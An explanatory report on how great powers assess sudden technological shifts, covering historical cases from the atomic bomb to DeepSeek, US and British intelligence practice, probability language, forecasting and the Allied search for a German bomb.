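# Strategic surprise from emerging technology: assessing sudden shifts in power between great powers

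## What strategic surprise is and what an assessment must answer

Great powers study one another's research as well as one another's armies. The analysts who do this work repeatedly ask whether a rival could use new technology to become much stronger before their own state can respond. Analysts asked this about the atomic bomb in the 1940s and ask it now about quantum computers and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, wrote in 1960 that every country lives with the nightmare of an opponent's breakthrough. Recent work such as Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026) repeats the line.

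The answer depends on time as much as on the technology. If a rival will have a new weapon in six years and a defence against it takes eight years to build, a state that starts today will be undefended for two years, and one that waits for proof will be undefended for longer. The real gap can be much larger. *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the National Academies' record of a 2009 symposium, includes the complaint that most US scientific and technical intelligence covered about the next five years, while buying a major new weapon system took roughly 20 years.

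### What counts as a surprise

A strategic surprise is an unexpected development that overturns a state's core planning assumptions and forces a major response. A technological surprise is a strategic surprise caused by a technology's existence, its timing, secret progress on it or a new use for it. Both definitions closely follow *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), an essay from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University.

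Whether a surprise is strategic depends, in their account, on who causes it, whom it surprises, how much it disrupts and what response it calls for. A rival's new capability can qualify even if the United States had it first. The person surprised must be someone who makes the relevant policy, so a development can meet this condition even if experts expected it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked US policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the company's papers.

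The condition about response is awkward because policymakers choose how to react, which makes the label somewhat discretionary, as Langan Riekhof and Lin accept. Under this definition, a government that panics over a harmless technology has suffered a strategic surprise. That is tolerable, but it means the label describes what happened to the surprised state's plans and doesn't establish whether the rival became stronger.

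Their framework then identifies the points in a technology's life at which it can surprise a government. A discovery may overturn accepted science, or an expected invention may arrive early. People may put a known device to an unplanned use, or adopt it much faster than anyone foresaw. Other effects appear only after decades, or only in combination with other inventions, as the internet needed cheap computers and phones before it changed daily life. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that unplanned uses and slow systemic effects are now the greater danger, because open publication makes it harder for a technology to appear without warning. Slow effects matter less for competition between great powers than for society at large, because a rival has time to acquire the technology. The printing press, for example, took half a century to spread across Europe.

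A narrower scheme, made for military use, comes from the Defense Warning Office of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, adopts it and sorts technological surprises into four types:

- A major breakthrough in science or engineering, which is rare. The study's example is the American stealth aircraft of the late Cold War, designed to escape Soviet radar.
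- The revelation of secret progress. At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had never stopped making biological agents, although Moscow had pledged to do so during the Nixon administration.
- Progress faster than expected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American estimates had predicted, as the Wilson Center notes.
- A new use of known technology. In 1940 Germany did not yet have the heavy tanks for which it later became famous. It grouped the tanks it had into panzer divisions, with mechanized infantry and air support, and drove them through weak points in the French line.

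The types overlap (the Soviet bomb was secret as well as early), but distinguishing them helps because each points to a different mistake, and so to a different thing to look for. They also show that knowing the science does not protect a country from surprise. German engineers in the Second World War knew that metal strips dropped from aircraft would blind radar, and had tested the idea. Germany stopped the work because it feared the British would hear of it and find a countermeasure. The British then used the same technique against German radar.

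Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) take a rival view of the source of surprise in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They argue that the signals usually exist but governments fail to put them together in time, a delay they call "integration lag". Their leading example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which several US agencies each held part of the relevant information. DeepSeek fits this account well, but a hidden biological weapons programme fits it much less well, because the missing piece was a fact that the other side was concealing. An analyst has to allow for both concealed facts and signals that governments fail to combine in time.

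### Surprise and shift

Surprise is best kept separate from a sudden shift in power, because either can occur without the other. Surprise depends on what observers believed. A sudden shift is a large change in the relative military or economic strength of states that happens faster than rivals can adjust to it. Writers often combine the two. For instance, a definition in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, counts as surprise only events so far from the victim's expectations that the opponent gains a major advantage.

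| | Large shift in strength | Little immediate shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | German panzer divisions in France, 1940 | Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, 1957 |
| **Little surprise** | The American atomic bomb, as Moscow saw it, 1945 | China's first nuclear test, 1964 |

The panzer divisions belong in the first cell because France and Britain had prepared for a different kind of war and lost the campaign before they could adapt. Sputnik alarmed the American public, but Eisenhower said in *The President's News Conference* (1957) that the satellite itself raised his apprehensions about security "not one iota". He did acknowledge that the Soviet rocket's thrust was important.

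The 1945 case is the least clear-cut, and it shows that surprise comes in degrees. A government can know about a weapon for years without believing in it enough to act. At the Potsdam conference that July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin showed little interest. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the project since the autumn of 1941, according to OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*, a history page of the US Department of Energy. The weapon's existence was therefore no surprise to him, but the historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, still calls Hiroshima "a shock and a surprise". Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and the bomb proved more destructive than Soviet agents had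 reported. Two weeks after the attack, Stalin turned a modest research effort into a crash programme.

China's first nuclear test belongs in the table's cell for little surprise and little immediate military effect. The State Department had announced the test in advance, and Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, said that it was no surprise and that nobody should overestimate its military significance. His claim about its significance mostly holds, because many years of work separate a first explosion from a stock of reliable weapons and the means to deliver them, though a president has reasons to say such things whether or not they are true.

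Some evidence suggests that technological surprise usually does not come with a shift in power, though it is hard to say how often it does. Tracy compared expectations with performance for four long-range weapons that Russia first used in the war in Ukraine: two hypersonic missiles, a ballistic missile and a glide bomb. Expectations were wrong in all four cases, too high for the hypersonic missiles and too low for the glide bomb. After the weapons were used, Western assessments converged on the view that each was effective but not revolutionary. The sample is only four weapons from one war, and it leaves out small drones, perhaps the war's most discussed innovation. Tracy also treats nuclear weapons as an exception to the pattern. Still, technological surprises usually seem to lead people to correct their beliefs, without transferring enough power to count as a shift.

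A lead is how long one state has a capability before its rival does. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was a little over four years. A long lead in a technology of little use produces no shift, because a shift is a change in strength.

### Relative strength and nuclear deterrence

A shift in power is a change in one state's strength relative to a rival's. If one state has 1,000 missiles and another has 500, and each builds 500 more, both have grown stronger, but the first state's advantage has fallen from 2:1 to 3:2. Relative economic strength also shifts, but more slowly. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year gains about a third in relative size over ten years compared with one that grows by 2 percent. A sudden shift in economic strength therefore requires a very large difference in growth rates.

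Counting is also a poor guide when the weapons differ in quality or the armies differ in skill, as France discovered in 1940. At the press conference on Sputnik, Eisenhower said that one knows nothing about the usefulness of Soviet missiles in war until one knows their accuracy.

Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison further. A state deters an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. The threat works only if the state has second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos.

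Suppose a state has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. The remaining fifteen are enough to devastate fifteen cities, whether the attacker has 300 warheads or 3,000, so the larger arsenal makes the attacker little safer. If the attacker also has defences that stop four in five of the surviving warheads, three still get through, enough to devastate three cities. The attacker would also be relying on defences it has never used in a real war.

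For this reason, a technology that only adds to a nuclear power's strength may change less than the raw comparison suggests, while one that could find submarines or reliably stop missiles might change a great deal. It also explains why a weak nuclear force can be worth having. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a State Department study from October 1963, which concluded that even a small Chinese arsenal would have direct military value as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory.

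### Quantum computers, AGI and superintelligence

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which may be single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, and whose state can combine 0 and 1 in varying proportions. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 qubits need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits returns only a single string of 0s and 1s. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make wrong answers cancel and right answers reinforce one another, as waves do, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. One is factoring very large numbers, for which the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method in 1994. Much of the public-key encryption that protects internet traffic is secure only while factoring, or a closely related problem, stays hard.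 Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers must combine many of them to get one reliable qubit. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption in wide use. Langan Riekhof and Lin name its arrival within the next couple of years as a possible surprise of timing.

AI is harder to pin down because analysts are trying to date the arrival of something that has no agreed definition. This report uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several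 others, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. There is more agreement that AGI should be judged by its performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2023 review of nine definitions, in which Morris and colleagues concluded that AGI need not be conscious and that whether it can do a task matters more than how it does it.

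The dispute over how to define AGI matters to an assessment of national power mostly because it causes confusion. Two agencies can give dates for AGI that are years apart while agreeing on everything the machines will be able to do. A system may also be far above human level in some fields and well below it in others, and a state could gain a military advantage from such a system before anyone would call it AGI.

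Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. For a state, having AGI would be somewhat like gaining a huge supply of skilled labour, because the owner can run as many copies as its computers allow. Superintelligence might find weapons or strategies that no number of human specialists would have found, so its value is much harder to estimate from past experience.

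### The questions in order

An assessment has to answer six questions. Is there a programme? When could it succeed? Is the alarm exaggerated? What would success be worth? How long would the lead last? What should the threatened state do? This order is sensible because an early mistake undermines the later answers. For example, there is no point in working out the value of a weapon that nobody is building. The American effort to assess China's bomb, which Burr documents from declassified files, illustrates each question.

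By 1960 it was clear that China had a nuclear programme, though its three known research reactors could not make enough material for weapons. In 1963 photographs from U-2 spy planes revealed a larger reactor at Baotou, and in the summer of 1964 satellite photographs revealed a test site. The date of a test was harder to predict. In 1962 analysts allowed for a test by early 1963 but thought it more likely to come after that year, perhaps several years later. In July 1963 a new estimate, based on the Baotou reactor, concluded that China could test a plutonium device by early 1964. The test came in October 1964, fairly close to the forecast date, but the forecast was based on the wrong material. The device used enriched uranium from a plant that analysts had thought could not produce enough of it in time.

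One office in the Defense Department raised most of the alarm. It assumed that Chinese nuclear forces would grow rapidly and warned in October 1964 that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Most other analysts expected China to gain less. The State Department's intelligence bureau expected China to avoid rash military action because it would remain weak relative to the United States and fear nuclear retaliation.

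China had no lead over the United States, but it was about to gain one over its neighbours, and officials in Washington worried that India in particular would try to close it. President Kennedy had been concerned enough to support contingency planning for a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A State Department study of April 1964 argued that the Chinese capability was not significant enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, and that a strike might miss important facilities and leave China still building the bomb. The United States did not attack, and it announced China's test in advance to reduce the impression it would make on the rest of the world.

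## Who assesses foreign technology, and by what methods

The forecasts of China's bomb came from agencies that disagreed but still had to produce joint estimates. The United States works in much the same way today. The National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior analysts, coordinates the joint judgements of the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the agencies had failed to share what they knew.

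Other agencies do most of the detailed work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs spies and analyses what they and others collect. In 2021 it opened one centre for China and another that covers technology. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces and their weapons, and has specialist centres for missiles and for medicine. The newer Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, including Chinese ones. It is part of the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence agency.

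The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates U.S. intelligence agencies, shrank from about 2,000 staff in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, and to little more than half its original size a month later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Supporters of the cuts argue that the office had outgrown its purpose. Many of the people who left stayed in government. In the first days under acting director Bill Pulte, six people lost their jobs and 45 returned to their home agencies, CBS News reported in *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. The worst loss for long-range assessment was probably at the National Intelligence Council, where about 20 people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

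Jay Clayton, who became director in August, is trying to undo part of this. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) relays an NBC News report from November that he had asked some of the former staff to return. Clayton also chairs the White House Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general), and in late November he became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He therefore oversees the estimates of foreign AI and helps make the policy they are supposed to inform. Intelligence services usually try to keep these jobs separate, because people who have chosen a policy tend to favor evidence that supports it.

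In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office has roughly the same role as the US National Intelligence Council, and Defence Intelligence covers foreign weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but often with the cooperation of American developers and mainly to look for dangers, so its work is only partly an assessment of rivals.

China publishes much less about how it judges foreign technology. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI brings threats, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Researchers at leading Chinese laboratories told the same reporters that their labs still trailed American ones by months or more. The state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information compiles a global AI index with Peking University. The 2026 edition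 puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries, according to Kommersant's *Миру следует опасаться китайского превосходства в области ИИ*, a Russian review of the foreign press. Chinese intelligence may tell the leadership something quite different in private.

### Estimates and the language of probability

An estimate is an agency's formal judgement of what is true or likely, including how certain the agency is. The most authoritative American kind, the National Intelligence Estimate, begins with a question and an outline. An analyst drafts an answer, the agencies argue over the wording, and any agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The agency heads then approve the result.

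This procedure is good at showing what the agencies jointly believe and where they differ, but it guards less well against an assumption that nearly all of them share. In a 2002 estimate of this kind, the agencies concluded that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that the agencies knew Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had deceived and obstructed inspectors. The agencies read the new evidence in that light. American forces found no such programme after the invasion. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on the nuclear part, which shows that the right to dissent is useful only if readers pay attention to the dissent.

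Analysts also have to express doubt in words that readers understand the same way. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant that the odds of an attack were about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

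American and British intelligence services now attach numbers to the words they use for probability, such as "likely". The American scale comes from a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and the British one from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| Wording | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (UK: remote chance) | 1–5% | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | 10–20% |
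| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (UK: realistic possibility) | 45–55% | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% |

On either scale, a large share of the events that analysts call "likely" should fail to happen, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad analysis. American estimates also separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. An analyst with one unreliable source might say that a rival will "probably" succeed, but with low confidence.

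### Indicators and open sources

Analysts who use warning indicators list in advance the steps a rival would have to take, such as buying special materials or building a test site, and then watch for each one. The value of a sign depends on how often it would appear if the rival had no weapons programme. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret weapons programme, and they see a sign that appears in 80 percent of real programmes and 20 percent of harmless ones. The chance rises to about 31 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 64 percent. But if both signs come from the same civilian power project, the second adds almost nothing.

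A list can also cover the wrong route to a technology. American analysts watched for a plutonium bomb in China, but China's first bomb used uranium. Satellite photographs of the test site were more useful, because China needed a test site whichever material it used.

Analysts also scan published papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the hard part is deciding which developments will matter. For example, suppose ten of 10,000 papers are important, and a screening method catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would receive about 500 false leads along with the nine real ones. AI can read the papers much faster than people can, but it makes the leads more reliable only if it also wrongly flags fewer unimportant papers.

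Scanning has other limits. Researchers on a secret project may stop publishing, companies may file patents for prestige or subsidies, and papers rarely show whether a device can be mass-produced. The open publication that helps analysts see new technology coming also helps more countries build it. In 2013, a commission ordered by Congress concluded that the spread of scientific discovery was raising the risk of surprise and urged the agencies to put new emphasis on scientific and technical intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Intelligence Challenged by Foreign Technological Innovation*.

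### Net assessment and the office that did it

Net assessment compares two sides' strengths and weaknesses, usually over many years, and examines how each will react to the other, whereas most intelligence work studies only the rival. Krepinevich, in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, uses the B-1 bomber as an example. The Soviet Union had long spent heavily on defending its enormous border against aircraft. An American bomber could therefore be worth buying partly because Moscow would respond by spending money on radars, fighters and missiles that could not threaten the United States. For illustration, a $30 billion bomber force that led the rival to spend $50 billion on defences would be useful even before it flew a mission. A study of Soviet weapons alone would not reveal this advantage.

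The argument's weak point is that it depends on predicting how a rival government will behave. If Moscow had ignored the bomber, the spending advantage would have disappeared. Net assessments are also hard to check for accuracy, because many look 20 or 30 years ahead and their readers may act to prevent what they describe.

The Pentagon set up its Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. Krepinevich, who once worked there, says it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. He credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. Senator Chuck Grassley, however, spent years questioning what the Pentagon was getting for the office's payments to outside contractors.

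On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesman suggested at the time that the office would reopen in a new form. Hegseth later restored it with a lower standing and a smaller budget, according to an October 2025 Washington Post report cited in the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*. Accounts that describe the office as abolished are out of date, but the closure did interrupt its research and disperse its staff.

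### Building the device, forecasting it and testing it

Sometimes the best way to learn whether a rival could make something is to try to make it under the same constraints. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience or access to secret information to design an atomic bomb from published science. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts judged workable. This was strong evidence that bomb design would not hold back a determined country. The experiment did not show whether any particular country was trying to build a bomb, and it did not cover producing the plutonium, which is most of the work.

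Langan Riekhof and Lin want more exercises in which scientists build prototypes under a rival's real limits. A team that had tried to train a model under the chip limits China faced might have been less surprised by DeepSeek. The danger is mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will reason and build as you would. Participants who know little about the rival's institutions and culture end up choosing what they would choose themselves if they had less money.

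Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask many people for probabilities on questions with definite answers, then score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a large tournament on world events. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, showed that some people forecast consistently better than others, and that training and teamwork help.

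Most of those questions concerned familiar kinds of events and resolved within about a year. Technological breakthroughs are harder to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked skilled forecasters and subject experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasters gave it about a 2 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts about 9 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One unlikely event does not discredit a forecaster, but a good record on elections and wars does not guarantee accurate forecasts about a fast-moving technology.

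Direct tests need the least inference. If a foreign company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, a government can run the model on its own computers and give it the same tasks as a domestic one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this with Chinese models. A test may understate the rival's capabilities because the company may have a better model that it has not released. It can overstate them if the test questions were in the model's training data. Results also depend on the tools and time that testers give the model.

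Test results also require caution when the tester belongs to a government that wants to be ahead. In 2025, the commerce secretary greeted the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models as proof that American AI "dominates". The measurements may be sound, but outsiders should read them separately from the press release.

### What the 2026 threat assessment offers

The *Annual Threat Assessment*, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March, is the best public sample of American judgement. The National Intelligence Council coordinated the report, which deals mainly with threats during the next year. Its chapter on technology is about two pages long and covers AI and quantum computing, both of which the agencies consider central to the competition with China.

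The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and state that it aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They note that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that it could help to design weapons and support cyber operations. They also insist that humans must keep control of the machines. The chapter does not estimate how far behind China is or how likely it is to meet the 2030 goal. It also does not discuss whether AI could speed up its own development, which would greatly affect how long any lead lasts.

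The agencies are more definite about the consequences of quantum computing than about its timing. They write that early developers "will" give their countries an extraordinary advantage, and that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, which no country has yet built, would endanger financial, medical and government data. But they give no date for such a machine. They call the timeframe for the transition to quantum computing "unclear" and list obstacles such as increasing the number of qubits and improving materials and software. They also write that qubits can encode exponentially more information than bits, which is misleading without the caveat that measurement limits how much of that information can be read out.

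Outside the technology chapter, the U.S. Intelligence Community uses standard terms for probability: Chinese officials "probably" fear that American missile defence will make Washington readier to use force, and rivals "almost certainly" will keep improving their missiles. It also makes some forecasts beyond its focus on the next year, projecting that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On AI and quantum computing, however, the agencies mostly write "will", "may" and "has the potential to". "May" is compatible with almost any probability, so a department that needs eight years to replace its encryption cannot tell from it whether the chance of a codebreaking machine within that time is nearer 5 percent or 50.

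Secrecy may explain some of these gaps. The council offers policymakers further detail in classified settings, and a rival could learn from a published date what American intelligence knows about its laboratories. Readers therefore can't tell from the public text whether the agencies have a private estimate.

Outside criticism has mostly concerned other chapters. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the treatment of AI and quantum computing as multipliers of rivals' operations. They object that the assessment hedges on cyber operations already under way and on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis, and that it omits positive trends in Europe. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish policy institute in Washington, and think that the United States habitually underestimates its adversaries. Their praise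 is fair for the choice of subjects, but the chapter contains few judgements that later events could prove wrong.

### Why warning fails

A warning is a message to decision makers that a harmful development may be coming, early enough for them to act. The classic study of how warnings fail is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before the attack of December 1941, the United States had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of the harbour. Its meaning seemed obvious after the attack, but Tokyo was also asking for shipping reports from other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to Southeast Asia, the Philippines or even Siberia. Wohlstetter called the useful clues signals and the irrelevant or misleading ones noise, and argued that observers can often separate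 them only after the event.

Noise also affects how people interpret the warnings that reach them. In late November Washington told the army commander in Hawaii that war might be near. He expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, placed more of the blame on leaders. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), he argued that sudden attacks often succeed despite warnings because the victim's leaders doubt them, wait for certainty or fear that a response will be expensive or provocative. False alarms make this worse. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973, but no attack came. In October, its leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

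Leaders can be wrong to ignore a warning just because earlier ones came to nothing. Suppose that preparing for a threat costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $200 billion. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of the threat exceeds 5 percent. If analysts warn each time the chance reaches 10 percent, nine warnings in ten will come to nothing, although leaders would have been right to act on every one. A politician who has paid to prepare for several threats that never came may well conclude that acting was a mistake.

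Technology gives leaders further reasons to wait. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that a warning may come too early to seem urgent, or may concern something that looks improbable beside the current crisis. Some leaders also dismiss experts whose message does not suit their plans. Reviews after a surprise still tend to focus on what analysts missed, which lets policymakers escape responsibility for their own inaction. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviewers to also ask why leaders ignored the warnings, why nobody had made a contingency plan and what harm the delay caused.

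This is a fair reply to the habit of blaming analysts. Betts had made a similar case in 1978, when he wrote that the worst errors come most often from the people who use intelligence. But analysts are sometimes at fault too. On Iraq, most of them were wrong about the weapons themselves. Analysts can also escape blame by warning of everything in terms too vague to act on, and a leader who hears only "may" and "unclear" has some excuse for doing nothing.

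Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers to press them to plan for events that seem unlikely. American and Israeli intelligence agencies have had contrarian units for decades, but those units challenge analysts. An advocate in a policy office would be closer to the people who decide, though they could ignore the advocate as easily as they ignored the original warning.

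## Finding a rival's secret research programme

Secrecy makes it hard to prove that a rival has a research programme, or that it has none. If a search finds nothing, the programme may not exist, or the analysts may have looked in the wrong places. During the Second World War, for example, Allied intelligence spent years looking for a German atomic bomb, though very few people in Germany were trying to build one.

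### The hunt for a German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In 1940 it captured about 1,200 tons of uranium ore in Belgium and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which helps a reactor run on natural uranium. Many of the physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

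The historian Alex Wellerstein has traced on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog how the fear of a German atomic bomb rose and faded. It peaked in June 1942, when Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists had seen the same possibilities and drawn the same conclusion, an error known as mirror imaging. They had seen the possibilities, but they judged a bomb too large an undertaking for the war and gave it less priority just as the Americans decided to build one. Compton's warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

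Britain had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a spy who worked as a chemist for a scientific publisher in Germany. The British could also follow Heisenberg's movements fairly easily, which suggested that he was not running a secret crash programme. They found no sign of the factories that a bomb would need, and by the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German effort was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final. He wrote in January 1944 that the British evidence was indirect and negative, and that someone still had to explain away the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

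The better a search is, the more reassuring it is when it finds nothing. Suppose analysts start with even odds that a crash programme exists, and their sources would notice such a programme nine times in ten. If the sources notice nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 9 percent. If they would notice it only half the time, the chance falls only to 33 percent. Groves did not know how good the British network was, and even 9 percent would have been a lot when the danger was a nuclear-armed Hitler. But, as Wellerstein points out, the remaining doubt was also convenient for Groves, because he could use it to justify nearly anything he wanted the Manhattan Project to do.

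Groves wanted direct evidence, so the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into captured laboratories. In Italy, two physicists told the team that a German bomb would probably take at least ten years. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory German scientists had used, said that they had made little progress. He also named several of them, whom the team could then look for. Documents found at Rennes and Eindhoven then pointed to the University of Strasbourg, according to Big Think.

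French tanks entered Strasbourg in late November 1944, and the Alsos team came close behind. It arrested several German physicists who had disguised themselves as medics, but they would not talk. The most important man, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away in Germany, but *A German Bomb* (The Concord Review, 2023) reports that he had left his papers and calculations behind. According to HistoryNet, the papers from Strasbourg included correspondence with Heisenberg, and Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, read them with a colleague that night. They showed that German physicists were still struggling with reactor experiments and had no bomb.

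Years later Goudsmit called this "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less certain, and both he and Groves wanted further proof. The mission also inspected laboratories and tested river water for the radioactivity that a large reactor might release. That proof came in the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured Heisenberg, most of his colleagues and about 1,100 tons of the missing Belgian ore. It also captured a small reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction, something the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

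Wellerstein thinks documents discovered since the Alsos mission show some limits to its work, though he is not persuaded by claims that Germany got much further. Alsos also required an army that could occupy the laboratories, and the United States had no such access to the Soviet Union. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Houghton contrasts the correct judgement of the German programme with the failure to foresee how soon the Soviet one would succeed.

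### The Manhattan Project as Moscow saw it

The American programme, the Manhattan Project, was much easier to notice. It cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town the army built around its uranium plants, grew to some 75,000 residents. Another large site, at Hanford in Washington state, made plutonium.

One of the earliest clues to reach Moscow was that British and American journals had almost stopped printing research on fission by 1941. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Edward Teller had urged their colleagues to stop publishing it in case the Nazis used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics, but Szilard's side gradually won. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the exchange from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb.

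In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading Western physicists who had been writing about it. Flerov concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

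Flerov was right to suspect a secret bomb programme when Western physicists stopped publishing on fission, although such silence can have other explanations. Many of them had moved to radar and would have stopped publishing on uranium even if nobody had been building a bomb. The clue was still fairly strong, because a whole active field had stopped publishing at once. Flerov's letter, which David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), may not have changed much, because Moscow was already receiving intelligence reports on the Allied work.

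Spies gave the Soviet Union information that it could not get from journals. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist refugee in Britain, began passing secrets to the Soviets in 1941, soon after he joined the British atomic project. He moved to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the same laboratory, offered his help to Soviet agents in the autumn of 1944, when he had just turned 19. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information. Because neither man knew that the other was a spy, the officials could check two separate accounts of the same design against each other.

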